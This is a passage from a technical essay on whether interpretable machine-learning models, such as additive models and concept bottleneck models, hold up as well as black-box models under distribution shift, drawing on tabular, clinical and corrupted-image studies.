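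A constraint such as additivity could make extrapolation more stable. Suppose the training data include many 80-year-olds and many people with low blood pressure, but nobody who is both. An additive model sums the two contributions it has learned, which is correct if the effects really are additive. A black box may have learned nothing that determines its answer for that combination. D'Amour and colleagues also suggest that building the right assumptions into training need not reduce ordinary accuracy, because many equally accurate models exist and the assumptions only select among them. But an interpretable model's assumptions may not be right for the task.

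Experimental evidence suggests that not fitting every training label can help a model on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 image networks on satellite photographs in which the region was misleadingly linked to the label, and they corrupted many of the labels. Among networks that fitted the corrupted training labels perfectly, those with higher ordinary accuracy had lower accuracy on shifted data. When early stopping, stronger regularisation or narrower layers prevented a perfect fit, higher ordinary accuracy again went with higher accuracy on shifted data. A small tree or a smooth additive model often can't memorise noisy labels either, so it might benefit in the same way. However, the networks tested were all black boxes, and a black box can get this benefit from early stopping without becoming interpretable.

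A small tree can lack the capacity to handle rare exceptions. Suppose training minimises the error rate plus a penalty of 0.01 per leaf. Giving an exceptional group its own leaf can reduce the error rate by at most the group's share of the data. If the group makes up 0.5% of cases, that reduction is at most 0.005, which is less than the penalty, so the best tree by this measure won't give the group its own leaf even if it gets every member wrong. A GA2M models only single features and pairs of features, so it can't capture an exception that depends on three or more at once, such as a drug that is dangerous only to patients with three particular conditions.

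Theory alone therefore doesn't predict whether interpretable models will do better or worse than black boxes in the tails. An interpretability constraint should help where the tail follows the same simple pattern as the rest of the data and hurt where the tail consists of exceptions to it.

### Accuracy on the line

The best evidence that equal averages usually do carry over comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained or collected more than 3,000 models, mostly for images, and plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data. After a rescaling of both axes, the points often fell close to a straight line:

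$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{shifted}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{ordinary}})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each shift. For 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. For satellite photographs from later years, with accuracy measured on the worst-performing region, it accounted for 98.4%.

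If two models lie on the same line relating ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy, equal ordinary accuracy means nearly equal shifted accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, even nearest-neighbour classifiers and random forests fell on the same line as deep networks, so concept bottleneck and prototype networks plausibly would too. Shifted accuracy is usually well below ordinary accuracy, so both models can lose a lot of accuracy and still be tied.

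In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that a model within $\epsilon/2$ of the best stays within $\epsilon$ of the best after a small enough shift in the inputs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and shifted distributions, a measure of how far apart they are, must be at most $\epsilon^2/8$. For a tolerance $\epsilon$ of two percentage points, this limit is 0.00005. If the only change is that a rare group becomes more common, the theorem then covers an increase from 1% of inputs to about 1.1%. Covering an increase to 2% would require a tolerance of about 16 points. The guarantee is also relative to the best available model, so it can hold even if every model gets worse.

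The relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data is weak in some important cases. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy at detecting tumours in tissue images scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%. The relationship was also weak for some artificial corruptions, including random pixel noise.

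Even a tight line can be misleading if the shifted test set mixes different kinds of input, because the set's average can hide a smaller tail. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched shifted test sets for groups of related images on which the pattern failed, and found such groups in widely used benchmarks. A search like this will turn up some odd subsets by chance, but the ones they report had coherent content. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* adds that many popular benchmarks contain no shift that would lower the accuracy of a model that relies on misleading correlations, so a straight line on those benchmarks is weak evidence about such shifts.

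If an interpretable model and a black box perform equally well on ordinary data, that is some evidence that they will also do so under mild shifts of a kind researchers have already tested. It is much weaker evidence that they will perform equally well at a new hospital, on a small subgroup or when a correlation reverses.

### How many tail cases a test needs

The standard test set for the 200 bird species has 5,794 photographs, so a tail of 1% is 58 photographs. If a model gets 70% of them right, the standard error of that figure is

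$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{58}} \approx 0.06$$

or 6 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 82%. If a second model were tested on another 58 photographs, the standard error of the difference would be about 8.5 points. The test would reliably detect only gaps of about 24 points or more, and it would miss the 19.8-point gap from the earlier example more than a third of the time.

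How many cases would it take to detect a 5-point gap? With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power), the number of tail cases per model is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}300$$

If the tail is 1% of ordinary data, finding that many cases takes a test set of about 130,000 per model.

Testing both models on the same cases requires a smaller sample, because cases that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the gap. Suppose the black box alone is right on 10% of tail cases and the interpretable model alone is right on 5%. The gap is still 5 points, but about 460 shared cases are enough to detect it. The reduction in sample size shrinks as the two models' errors become less related.

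D'Amour and colleagues ran into this problem with a network that classifies skin conditions. Its accuracy varied more between seeds on some skin types than on the test set as a whole. Chance could easily explain the extra variation for one skin type, which had 437 images. It was a less likely explanation for another, which had 798, but the researchers still called that result exploratory. A finding of "no significant difference" on a few dozen rare cases is therefore very weak evidence that two models perform equally well on them, and the confidence interval is more informative than the significance test.

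### What a sound comparison reports

The two models should have the same training data and, for images, the same backbone (the network that extracts features). Otherwise the backbone can determine the result. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiments, a larger network with more pretraining scored 55.5% on pixelated images, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. A concept bottleneck built on the larger network could easily beat an ordinary ResNet-50 even if its concepts contributed nothing. Each design also needs several training runs to show how much the results vary between random seeds.

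A test of tail performance should use groups of inputs on which models tend to do worse. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examines benchmarks for methods meant to stop models relying on misleading correlations. It found that the best method on one benchmark was the second worst on another. It proposes that a valid benchmark should make ordinary training do worse on some groups than others, give different methods different scores, and rank methods much as similar benchmarks do. One image benchmark, ImageNetBG, met none of these conditions. A tie between two models on such a benchmark is weak evidence that they perform equally well in the tails.

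An evaluation should test both models on the same tail cases and report the gap on ordinary inputs (the clean gap) beside the tail gap. If a concept bottleneck is 5 points behind a black box on clear photographs and 6 points behind on foggy ones, fog added only 1 point to the deficit. If the two models are level on clear photographs, fog added all 6 points, and the average has hidden the concept bottleneck's weakness on foggy images.

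Comparisons should include absolute scores as well as the drop from ordinary to tail inputs, because the drop alone can favour the worse model. Suppose fog cuts a black box's accuracy from 90% to 70% and a concept bottleneck's from 80% to 64%. The bottleneck looks more robust because it loses 16 points instead of 20, but it still misidentifies more birds in fog. A small tail gap between models can also mislead. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 copies averaged 9% accuracy on images with the most severe loss of contrast. If an interpretable model also scored 9%, the tail gap would be zero, but both models would be too inaccurate to use on those images.

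## Do interpretable tabular models hold up when the data shift?

The most direct test so far favours the interpretable model. Dimitriadis and colleagues held out regions of tabular datasets, and an additive model lost less accuracy in those regions than LightGBM did on 18 of 22 datasets. But they tested only one kind of shift and one black box, and the 22 datasets exclude those on which the additive model failed worst. Several studies have also compared boosted trees with logistic regression in new hospitals, and there the boosted trees did better.

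### Predicting where there are no data

Shifted rows may lie outside the range of the training data, as when a model trained on patients under 90 scores a 101-year-old. An additive model's prediction then depends on how each curve continues past its last data point.

- A curve built from trees, as in an EBM, is a staircase, and its last step runs on flat. The scorecard for intensive-care patients in Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2023), *Fast and Interpretable Mortality Risk Scores for Critical Care Patients*, has curves of this shape. It gives 11 points for ages 74 to 80 and 13 for any age above 80, so patients of 81 and 101 get the same 13.
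- A linear term keeps its slope. If the model adds a fixed amount of risk per year up to 90, it adds the same amount for every year after that.
- A spline is a curve made of short polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots. The last piece of a cubic spline would continue as a cubic, which can soon reach absurd values, so programmers often hold it flat or straight beyond the last knot.
- Some additive models use a small neural network for each curve. With the common ReLU design, the curve is a straight line beyond its last bend. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) found that ReLU networks generally extrapolate well only if the true relationship is straight too.

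The training data can't show which continuation beyond their range is right. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) illustrates this with the sine function and its ninth-degree Taylor polynomial, an approximation that is accurate near zero. Between −2 and 2, the two differ by less than 0.0001, which ordinary noise would hide. At 8, the sine is about 0.99 and the polynomial is about 150. No test on noisy data from the training range can then separate such functions, so predictions outside that range depend on the type of model the analyst chose.

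Black boxes have the same problem. LightGBM adds up trees, so its predictions also go flat outside the range of the training data, and an EBM has no obvious advantage there. A model also doesn't need to be interpretable to have a sensible default outside that range. *Engression* (2023) reports that neural network predictions tend to become uncontrollable outside the data and proposes a regression method that falls back on a straight line when one of its main assumptions fails.

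Additive models and trees differ more when each feature is within its usual range but the combination of values is missing from the training data. Suppose a training set has small new houses at 200,000, small old houses at 150,000 and large new houses at 400,000, but no large old houses. An additive model learns from the small houses that old houses sell for 50,000 less, so it predicts 350,000 for a large old house. A tree that splits on size first has only new houses in its "large" branch, so it can't split on age there and predicts 400,000. Which prediction is closer depends on whether age also lowers the price of large houses.

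### A search for holes that are hard to fill

Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this with CoGA2M, a GA2M built from splines. They first ran it on TALENT, a collection of 300 tabular datasets with results for about 30 other models. Without tuning, CoGA2M ranked 11th of 29 in regression and 7th of 32 in classification.

They then compared it with LightGBM on regression datasets that had only numerical columns. For each one, a program searched for a hole that would be hard to fill:

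1. The program picks a connected region in the interior of the data. Rows inside the region become the test set. Of the other rows, 90% become training data and 10% validation data.
2. A simple model trains on the rows outside the region and predicts the rows inside. For 28 of the 40 datasets, this was a nearest-neighbour model, which averages the most similar training rows. For the other 12, it was a support vector machine, which usually fits a smooth function.
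3. An evolutionary algorithm tries 20 regions at a time and moves towards those where the simple model does worst. The program saves a cut each time the score reaches a new low.
4. After five searches, the researchers keep the cuts with the lowest scores. In the final comparison, this left between 1 and 53 cuts per dataset.

They scored both models with $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

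Here $y_i$ is an actual outcome, $\hat{y}_i$ the prediction and $\bar{y}$ the average outcome in the test set. A perfect model scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. There is no lower limit. The researchers then compared how far each model's score changed between ordinary test data and the cuts:

$$\Delta\Delta = \big(R^2_{\text{GA2M, cut}} - R^2_{\text{GA2M, ordinary}}\big) - \big(R^2_{\text{LightGBM, cut}} - R^2_{\text{LightGBM, ordinary}}\big)$$

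On concrete strength, the GA2M's score fell by 0.193 and LightGBM's by 0.455, so $\Delta\Delta$ is −0.193 + 0.455 = 0.262. A positive value means the GA2M's score fell less.

Over 22 datasets, the GA2M lost 0.30 on average and LightGBM lost 0.55, which gives a mean $\Delta\Delta$ of 0.247. A bootstrap, which recalculates the mean on many random resamples of the datasets, gave a p-value of 0.006 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.49. The table shows $R^2$ on six of the 22 datasets and, in the last row, on one that the researchers excluded.

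| Dataset | GA2M, ordinary | GA2M, cut | LightGBM, ordinary | LightGBM, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 0.934 | 0.750 | 0.909 | 0.478 |
| Airfoil noise | 0.920 | 0.704 | 0.938 | 0.578 |
| Miami house prices | 0.933 | 0.199 | 0.929 | −0.256 |
| Treasury | 0.995 | 0.904 | 0.992 | −0.275 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | 0.611 | 0.119 | 0.824 | 0.474 |
| Temperature forecasts | 0.924 | 0.111 | 0.933 | 0.748 |
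| Computer activity (excluded) | 0.977 | −231.8 | 0.979 | −5.5 |

Subtracting these scores gives slightly different drops from the ones the paper lists, but for each of the 22 datasets, the model that lost more is the same in both sets of drops.

The mean exaggerates the typical advantage. The median $\Delta\Delta$ is about 0.12, and without the two largest values the mean falls to about 0.10. The evidence that the GA2M tends to lose less is more convincing than the evidence for how much less. If each model were equally likely to lose less on any dataset, the GA2M would do so on 18 or more of the 22 only about 0.2% of the time.

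$\Delta\Delta$ compares only drops in score, so the scores themselves matter too. On ordinary data the two models had nearly the same average $R^2$, 0.83 for the GA2M and 0.82 for LightGBM. The interpretable model did better in the tails, which these averages don't show. On the cuts, the GA2M scored higher on 16 of the 22 datasets, and its median lead was about 0.14.

### Why the result is weaker than it looks

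The 22 datasets come from an original 40. The researchers dropped any dataset where both models scored below 0 on the cuts, above 0.9 on the cuts, or below 0.5 on ordinary data. According to the paper's text, these groups contain 13, 3 and 6 datasets, with 2 datasets falling into two groups, which would leave 20. The supplement lists 12, 3 and 6, with 3 overlapping, which leaves 22. A dataset of laptop prices may explain part of the mismatch. Both models scored below 0 on its cuts (−0.01 and −2.36), so the first rule should have removed it, but it stayed in and has the largest $\Delta\Delta$, 2.117. Without it, the mean is 0.16.

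The first exclusion rule causes a bigger problem. It drops datasets on which both models failed, but the size of a failure matters to anyone who acts on the prediction. On two excluded datasets about computer activity, the GA2M's $R^2$ fell to −111 and −232, while LightGBM's was about −5.5. An $R^2$ of −232 means the typical error is about 15 times the standard deviation of the outcomes. Over all 40 datasets, the median $\Delta\Delta$ is about 0.05 and the GA2M lost less on 24, but a split of 24 to 16 could easily be chance.

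The search's method of choosing cuts may also have favoured the GA2M. Nearest-neighbour models and boosted trees both predict from averages of training rows, so a hole where a nearest-neighbour model predicts badly may be unusually hard for LightGBM too. The mean $\Delta\Delta$ was 0.31 on the 16 datasets with nearest-neighbour cuts and 0.07 on the 6 with support-vector cuts, which included the GA2M's two worst failures. Dimitriadis and colleagues preferred the nearest-neighbour cuts because they expected those to bias the comparison least. There are too few datasets to settle whether the type of cut favoured the GA2M.

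LightGBM was also the only black box tested. Its predictions change in steps, while the GA2M's follow smooth curves, so the GA2M's advantage could come from smoothness instead of additivity. A neural network, which is also smooth, might have filled the holes just as well. Dimitriadis and colleagues credit both properties. They argue that fitting a curve for one feature only requires training rows across that feature's range, so a hole in the full table still leaves data for most of each curve. But they set the weight on their smoothness penalty to zero, so any smoothness came from other parts of the design, such as splines with only four knots.

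The result may also not carry over fully to EBMs, because they build their surfaces for pairs of features differently. In CoGA2M, each surface is a sum of products of single-feature curves, so rows outside a hole can still determine the surface inside it. An EBM fits its surfaces with small trees, which have no such products, so it might do worse in the same holes.

The cuts also contain no correlation shift, so this test would not have exposed a misleading pattern like the one about asthma patients.

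### Could a person read the model that did well?

CoGA2M has a surface for every pair of features, which makes $n(n-1)/2$ surfaces for $n$ features. A table with 20 columns therefore produces 190 surfaces as well as 20 curves. Each surface is the sum of seven parts: a linear and a cubic version at each of three resolutions (4, 16 and 64 knots), plus the plain product of the two features. The researchers add the parts into one picture per pair, which still leaves 210 pictures, including the 20 curves.

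*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a smaller EBM, which predicts whether a patient will return to intensive care within three days. Two senior physicians and the model's developer inspected its 80 curves and 5 surfaces in four hours, or about three minutes each. At that rate, 210 pictures would take about ten hours. The team rejected all five surfaces as uninterpretable. They could see how risk varied with, for example, age and variation in blood acidity, but not what that meant for a patient.

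Dimitriadis and colleagues' plots mark where the training rows lie, which helps a reader see where the data run out. Some curves and surfaces bend sharply in the empty regions, and the plots don't show whether those bends are good guesses. A version without feature pairs would be much easier to read, but it did worse on the datasets the researchers tried. So the GA2M that beat LightGBM in the holes is interpretable in form, but few people could read all of it on a wide table.

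### Which interpretable models cope best?

Interpretable models also differ from one another under shift. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared nine interpretable regression methods on 137 datasets and seven interpretable classification methods on 79.

To create a shift in regression, they trained models on three quarters of the range of outcomes and tested them on the remaining quarter. For house prices, this could mean training on the cheapest three quarters of houses and testing on the most expensive quarter. They repeated this with each quarter as the test set.

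On ordinary data, the EBM ranked first, followed by symbolic regression, IGANN and a polynomial model. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data. IGANN is an additive model whose curves start as straight lines and bend only where the data require it. Under shift, the EBM, symbolic regression and IGANN still ranked highest, while the polynomial model and decision trees fell in the rankings. LASSO, a linear model that drops weak features, held up better than those two.

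How the models compute their predictions helps explain these changes. A regression tree predicts the average outcome of the training rows in a leaf, so it can never predict more than the highest outcome in the training data. If every house in the test set is more expensive than that, the tree underestimates all of them. An EBM adds contributions from the features, so a house that is large, new and well located can get a higher total than any house in the training data. Polynomial terms can overshoot because squares and products grow quickly outside the range of the training data.

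The comparison uses ranks, so it doesn't show how much accuracy each model kept. An EBM could stay first while predicting badly.

In classification, the models had no consistent ranking on ordinary or shifted data, except that the EBM was slightly ahead on ordinary data. But the test is a poor measure of robustness, because the shift only changed the share of positive cases, by up to a factor of two, and F1 varies with that share even if the classifier's error rates on positive and negative cases stay the same. For example, a classifier that finds 80% of positive cases and wrongly flags 10% of negative ones has an F1 of 0.73 when 20% of cases are positive and 0.82 when 40% are.

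Billa and colleagues included no boosted trees or deep networks, so their results can't show whether any interpretable model matches a black box under shift. The results can help someone who has already decided to use an interpretable model, but dataset characteristics, such as how close the data are to linear, were less reliable under shift than on ordinary data for predicting which of two regression models would perform better.

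### Shifts that happened in real data

Artificial splits of a dataset may differ from the shifts that occur in use. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) introduced the main benchmark of natural shifts in tabular data, which has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. In one, a model trained on students from some schools predicts whether students at other schools will answer their next question correctly. Tuned boosted trees were between about 1 and 34 percentage points less accurate on shifted data than on ordinary data.

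Dimitriadis and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no systematic study of how additive models behave under shift. TableShift supports only an indirect argument, because its 19 methods include boosted trees, neural networks and training procedures meant to improve robustness, but no additive model, small tree or logistic regression. Gardner and colleagues found that accuracy on shifted data was correlated with accuracy on ordinary data, as it is for many image models. Ordinary accuracy and the change in the share of positive cases together explained 99% of the variation in shifted accuracy. If EBMs follow the same pattern, those that match black boxes on ordinary data should roughly match them under these shifts too.

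The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it seems of how two models compare on a single task, because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty and most of the variation probably lies between them. One design could be several points worse than another on a particular task and barely change the overall figure.

Tabular foundation models show a similar pattern. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of them on three TableShift tasks and found that AUC fell by 0.003 to 0.060 under shift. Models that did better on ordinary data tended to do better on shifted data, although the two best models under shift on a home-loan task were only average on ordinary data. The results give no sign that foundation models are unusually robust, but they suggest that much of their lead over other models would survive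 such shifts. Foundation models can also fail badly on some groups. In a simulation from *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026), TabPFN-3 averaged about 66% accuracy across groups but only about 31% on the worst one.

### Taking a model to a new hospital

Medicine offers direct comparisons, because researchers often test a model on patients from another hospital or country. Three such studies tested XGBoost and logistic regression on the same new patients:

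- *Construction and validation of prognostic models in critically Ill patients with sepsis-associated acute kidney injury* tested models on patients at a hospital in Hangzhou, China, who were older than the training patients.
- *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model for obesity-depression comorbidity in Korean and US adults* trained models on Korean adults and tested them on Americans. Despite the title, its main model is XGBoost, a black box.
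- *Multicenter machine learning prediction of postoperative heart failure in elderly patients* tested models on a separate group of surgical patients.

The table gives the AUC of each model on the new patients.

| Prediction task | XGBoost | Logistic regression | Tail gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis with kidney injury, 7 days | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Sepsis with kidney injury, 14 days | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.07 |
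| Sepsis with kidney injury, 28 days | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Obesity with depression | 0.886 | 0.778 | 0.108 |
| Heart failure after surgery | 0.92 | 0.862 | 0.058 |

XGBoost performed best in every comparison. In the obesity study, a single decision tree had an AUC of 0.667, even lower than logistic regression's. Replacing boosted trees with the simplest interpretable models would have made predictions for these new patients clearly worse.

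The shift may not have caused the gap. Boosted trees usually beat linear models on ordinary data too, so logistic regression may have been just as far behind at the original hospitals. All three studies also present XGBoost as their best model, and a team developing one model may put less effort into the others. None of these comparisons includes an EBM, which comes much closer to boosted trees than a linear model does on ordinary benchmarks.

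A more flexible model doesn't always predict better after a shift. In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of human cells in the laboratory, XGBoost and ridge regression (a linear model that penalises large weights) did about equally well when trained on one cell line and tested on another. Both did poorly when trained on measurements from day 2 and tested on day 7. The paper concludes that the biology itself had changed, which extra flexibility could not fix.

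Interpretable scores can transfer well to new hospitals. Zhu and colleagues trained a 15-variable score on records from one Boston hospital and tested it on eICU, a database from other American hospitals. Its AUC was 0.836 in Boston and 0.859 on eICU, where it beat SAPS II, an older clinical score, by 0.015. On eICU they compared it only with clinical scores like SAPS II, so the study doesn't show how a black box would have done there. They compared it with random forests and boosted trees on the Boston data, where random forests scored highest.

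Zhu and colleagues also used medical knowledge to constrain some scores so that risk could move in only one direction as certain measurements changed. For example, risk could not fall as a patient's bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble, rose. Scores with this constraint predicted better on the new data, eICU, than scores without it. Boosted-tree models can use the same kind of constraint, so the benefit isn't limited to readable models.

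Hegselmann and colleagues' readmission study comes closest to testing an EBM under a real clinical shift, because they held back the most recent patients at their hospital in Münster for the final test. On those patients, the EBM had an AUC of 0.680 and a boosted-tree model had 0.665, a difference well within the variation between training runs. They also report an external validation on a Boston database, where the EBM had an AUC of 0.760 and the boosted-tree model had 0.772. But they retrained both models on the Boston data first, so this validation doesn't test how well either model transfers from one hospital to the other.

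While inspecting the EBM, the clinicians found a shift in the Münster data. The hospital had changed how it measured blood-clotting time in 2019, so the model's five curves for that measurement no longer applied, and the clinicians removed them. The boosted-tree model kept its clotting features and scored about the same as the EBM, so finding the shift brought no clear advantage in accuracy on this test.

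## Do concept bottleneck models hold up on corrupted images?

Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) hold up about as well as a black box on corrupted images of everyday objects, but they can do much worse on similar-looking bird species. In the most direct test so far, Zhang and colleagues compared three CBMs with a black box that uses the same image encoder. Blur, noise and missing pixels left the gaps between the CBMs and the black box almost unchanged on ImageNet, but widened them from 4–6 points to 8–24 on birds.

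### Three concept layers on one encoder

All three CBMs use the same frozen copy of CLIP, which turns a photograph into an encoding of 512 numbers. A concept layer turns the encoding into concept scores, and a linear head combines the scores into an answer. Only the concept layers differ in kind:

- Prasse, Knab and colleagues (2024), in *DCBM*, introduced a model of that name whose concepts are pieces of training photographs. A segmentation program cuts the photographs into regions, CLIP encodes the resulting crops, and a clustering algorithm groups similar ones. Each group becomes one concept.
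- Label-free CBM (LF-CBM) starts from phrases that a language model suggested, such as "a long, flowing tail", and learns to score each phrase from the encoding.
- Post-hoc CBM (PCBM) uses CLIP's own encodings of concept names on ImageNet. On birds it uses the 112 labelled attributes from Koh and colleagues' model. For each attribute, it learns the direction that best separates encodings of birds with the attribute from encodings of birds without it.

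Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and on the 5,794 test photographs of CUB, the standard collection of 200 bird species. They corrupted each photograph in ten ways at five severities. Four of the corruptions (motion blur, Gaussian noise, JPEG compression and fog) come from an existing benchmark. The other six imitate camera or transmission faults, such as dead pixels, dust and lost scan lines. The concept layers and heads were trained only on clean photographs.

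### From cockatoo to egret

One example traces a photograph of a sulphur-crested cockatoo through DCBM. The corruption is random pixel dropout at severity level 3, which blanks about 7% of the pixels.

1. CLIP encodes the damaged photograph. Across ImageNet, encodings with this much dropout have an average cosine similarity of 0.73 to the encodings of the clean versions. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when their directions are unrelated.
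2. The concept layer compares the encoding with 2,048 stored crops. A softmax function then turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, so the average share is about 0.00049. The top concept for the clean photograph has a share of 0.00066, which drops to 0.00058 in the damaged one.
3. The model standardises each share $a_k$ with the concept's average $\mu_k$ and spread $\sigma_k$ on clean photographs:

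$$\tilde{a}_k = \frac{a_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

For this concept $\sigma_k$ is only 0.00003, so the drop of 0.00008 takes the standardised value from +4.4 to +1.6.

4. The head multiplies each standardised value by a weight for each class and adds up the results. The top concept's contribution to the cockatoo's total shrinks by about 64%. Other concepts move as well, and the American egret ends up with the highest total.

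Reordering the concepts doesn't always change the prediction. Motion blur at the same severity also reordered the concepts for this photograph, but their combined contributions still led the model to predict a cockatoo.

### The tail gap

The black box in this comparison is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's 512 numbers. It also computes a weighted sum, but the numbers have no names, so a reader can't interpret its weights. Because the probe and the CBMs share an encoder, any difference in accuracy must come from what happens after the encoder.

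The table gives accuracy in per cent. Corrupted accuracy is the average over the ten corruptions at the third severity, and each gap is the probe's accuracy minus the CBM's.

| Dataset | Model | Concepts | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Clean gap | Tail gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Linear probe | – | 79.7 | 56.7 | – | – |
| ImageNet | LF-CBM | 4,589 | 75.5 | 53.2 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
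| ImageNet | PCBM | 4,589 | 72.0 | 49.7 | 7.7 | 7.0 |
| ImageNet | DCBM | 2,048 | 69.8 | 45.1 | 9.9 | 11.6 |
| CUB | Linear probe | – | 81.4 | 59.1 | – | – |
| CUB | LF-CBM | 329 | 75.1 | 39.7 | 6.3 | 19.4 |
| CUB | PCBM | 112 | 77.7 | 50.8 | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| CUB | DCBM | 1,024 | 75.8 | 35.1 | 5.6 | 24.0 |

On ImageNet, corruption narrowed the gap by 0.7 points for both LF-CBM and PCBM and widened it by 1.7 points for DCBM. Most of the gap was already present on clean photographs. On CUB, corruption widened the gap by 13.1 points for LF-CBM, 4.6 for PCBM and 18.4 for DCBM. With 5,794 test photographs, the standard error of an accuracy score is at most about 0.7 points, so the random choice of photographs can't explain increases this large.

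The CUB results clearly show that models with similar scores on clean images can differ more on corrupted ones. On clean bird images, the three CBMs are within 3 points of one another and within about 6 of the probe. Someone choosing between DCBM and LF-CBM on those scores would slightly prefer DCBM, which does 4.6 points worse than LF-CBM on corrupted images. Two of the study's four researchers, Prasse and Keuper, helped develop DCBM, so a bias against it is unlikely.

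Zhang and colleagues also tested CLIP without further training, by choosing the class name whose encoding best matches the photograph's. It correctly classified 55.4% of the clean bird photographs, about 20 points below the CBMs. On corrupted photographs it scored 41.0%, higher than both LF-CBM and DCBM, so their advantage from training on birds had disappeared.

The probe's accuracy on corrupted images is available only at severity 3, so the tail gap at severity 5, the worst level, is unknown. The CBMs did badly at that level, averaging 27–35% accuracy on ImageNet and 16–29% on CUB, and scoring 3–9% under Gaussian noise.

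The results also come from only one encoder, a mid-sized version of CLIP, and from artificial corruptions. Three of the ten corruptions blank or flip scattered pixels, so the average weights that kind of fault heavily. Real faults, such as a dirty lens or a failing sensor, might affect the models differently.

### Why did the gap widen on birds?

The encoder isn't the reason, because corruption affected its encodings about equally on both datasets. At the worst severity, the average cosine similarity between clean and corrupted encodings was 0.72 on ImageNet and 0.73 on CUB. At the third severity, the probe lost 23.0 points of accuracy on ImageNet and 22.3 on CUB. The corrupted encodings still held enough information to identify many birds that the CBMs got wrong.

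For LF-CBM and PCBM this is surprising, because every step after the encoder is linear. With $z$ for the encoding, $C$ for the concept vectors, $\mu$ and $D$ for the averages and spreads used in standardising, and $W$ and $b$ for the head, the class totals are

$$W D^{-1}(Cz - \mu) + b = (W D^{-1} C)\,z + \text{constant}$$

The probe also multiplies $z$ by a matrix and adds a constant. So each of these CBMs is a linear classifier on the encoding, like the probe, except that its predictions have to go through the concepts.

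How much that restricts a model depends partly on the number of concepts. With 512 or more independent concept vectors, the head could in principle reproduce any linear probe exactly. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) showed that the meaning of the concepts matters little for this. They replaced the concepts with random directions. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of directions until it matched that of a model with no bottleneck. CBMs with real concepts were about as accurate as CBMs with the same number of random directions.

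All three ImageNet banks have far more than 512 concepts, which may partly explain why the gaps there stayed stable. On CUB, LF-CBM and PCBM have fewer than 512. But a shortage of concepts can't explain the main pattern on CUB, where the model with the most concepts has the largest tail gap and the model with the fewest has the smallest. Cutting DCBM's bank from 1,024 concepts to 128 well-chosen ones raised its accuracy on corrupted images by 9.0 points.

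The amount of training data is a more plausible explanation. The ImageNet heads learned from about 1,150 photographs per class, and the CUB heads from about 27 per species. DCBM's CUB head has 1,024 × 200, or about 205,000, weights to learn from 5,394 photographs. Many combinations of concepts will fit so few photographs equally well, and training on clean photographs does not favor the combinations that still work on noisy images. LF-CBM has about 66,000 such weights and PCBM about 22,000, and the three models' tail gaps follow the same order.

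Three models are too few to establish that pattern, and the probe doesn't fit it. The probe has about 102,000 weights, more than LF-CBM or PCBM, and it held up best. PCBM's bird concepts also differ from the others in that they come from people's labels of real photographs.

Fine-grained classes probably contribute as well. Every photograph in CUB shows a bird, so a concept such as "feathers" should score about the same in all the clean ones, with little spread. A corruption can then shift a score by more than the difference between two species. Dividing by a small spread doesn't itself destroy information, because the head could compensate with a smaller weight. DCBM seems especially vulnerable, since its softmax leaves spreads of around 0.00001. When specks covered 2% of the photograph, DCBM lost about 7 points on ImageNet and 29 on CUB, while PCBM lost about 9 on CUB.

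Nobody has yet distinguished between these explanations. One test would be to train the ImageNet heads on 27 photographs per class. If the tail gap then widened as it did on CUB, scarce data would be the likelier cause.

### A failure that simple monitors can miss

A CBM gives no sign that its concepts have changed. At the highest corruption severity, the top concept differed from the clean photograph's in 82–91% of ImageNet photographs, depending on the model, and in 89–100% of CUB photographs. On average, fewer than two of the clean photograph's top five concepts stayed in the top five.

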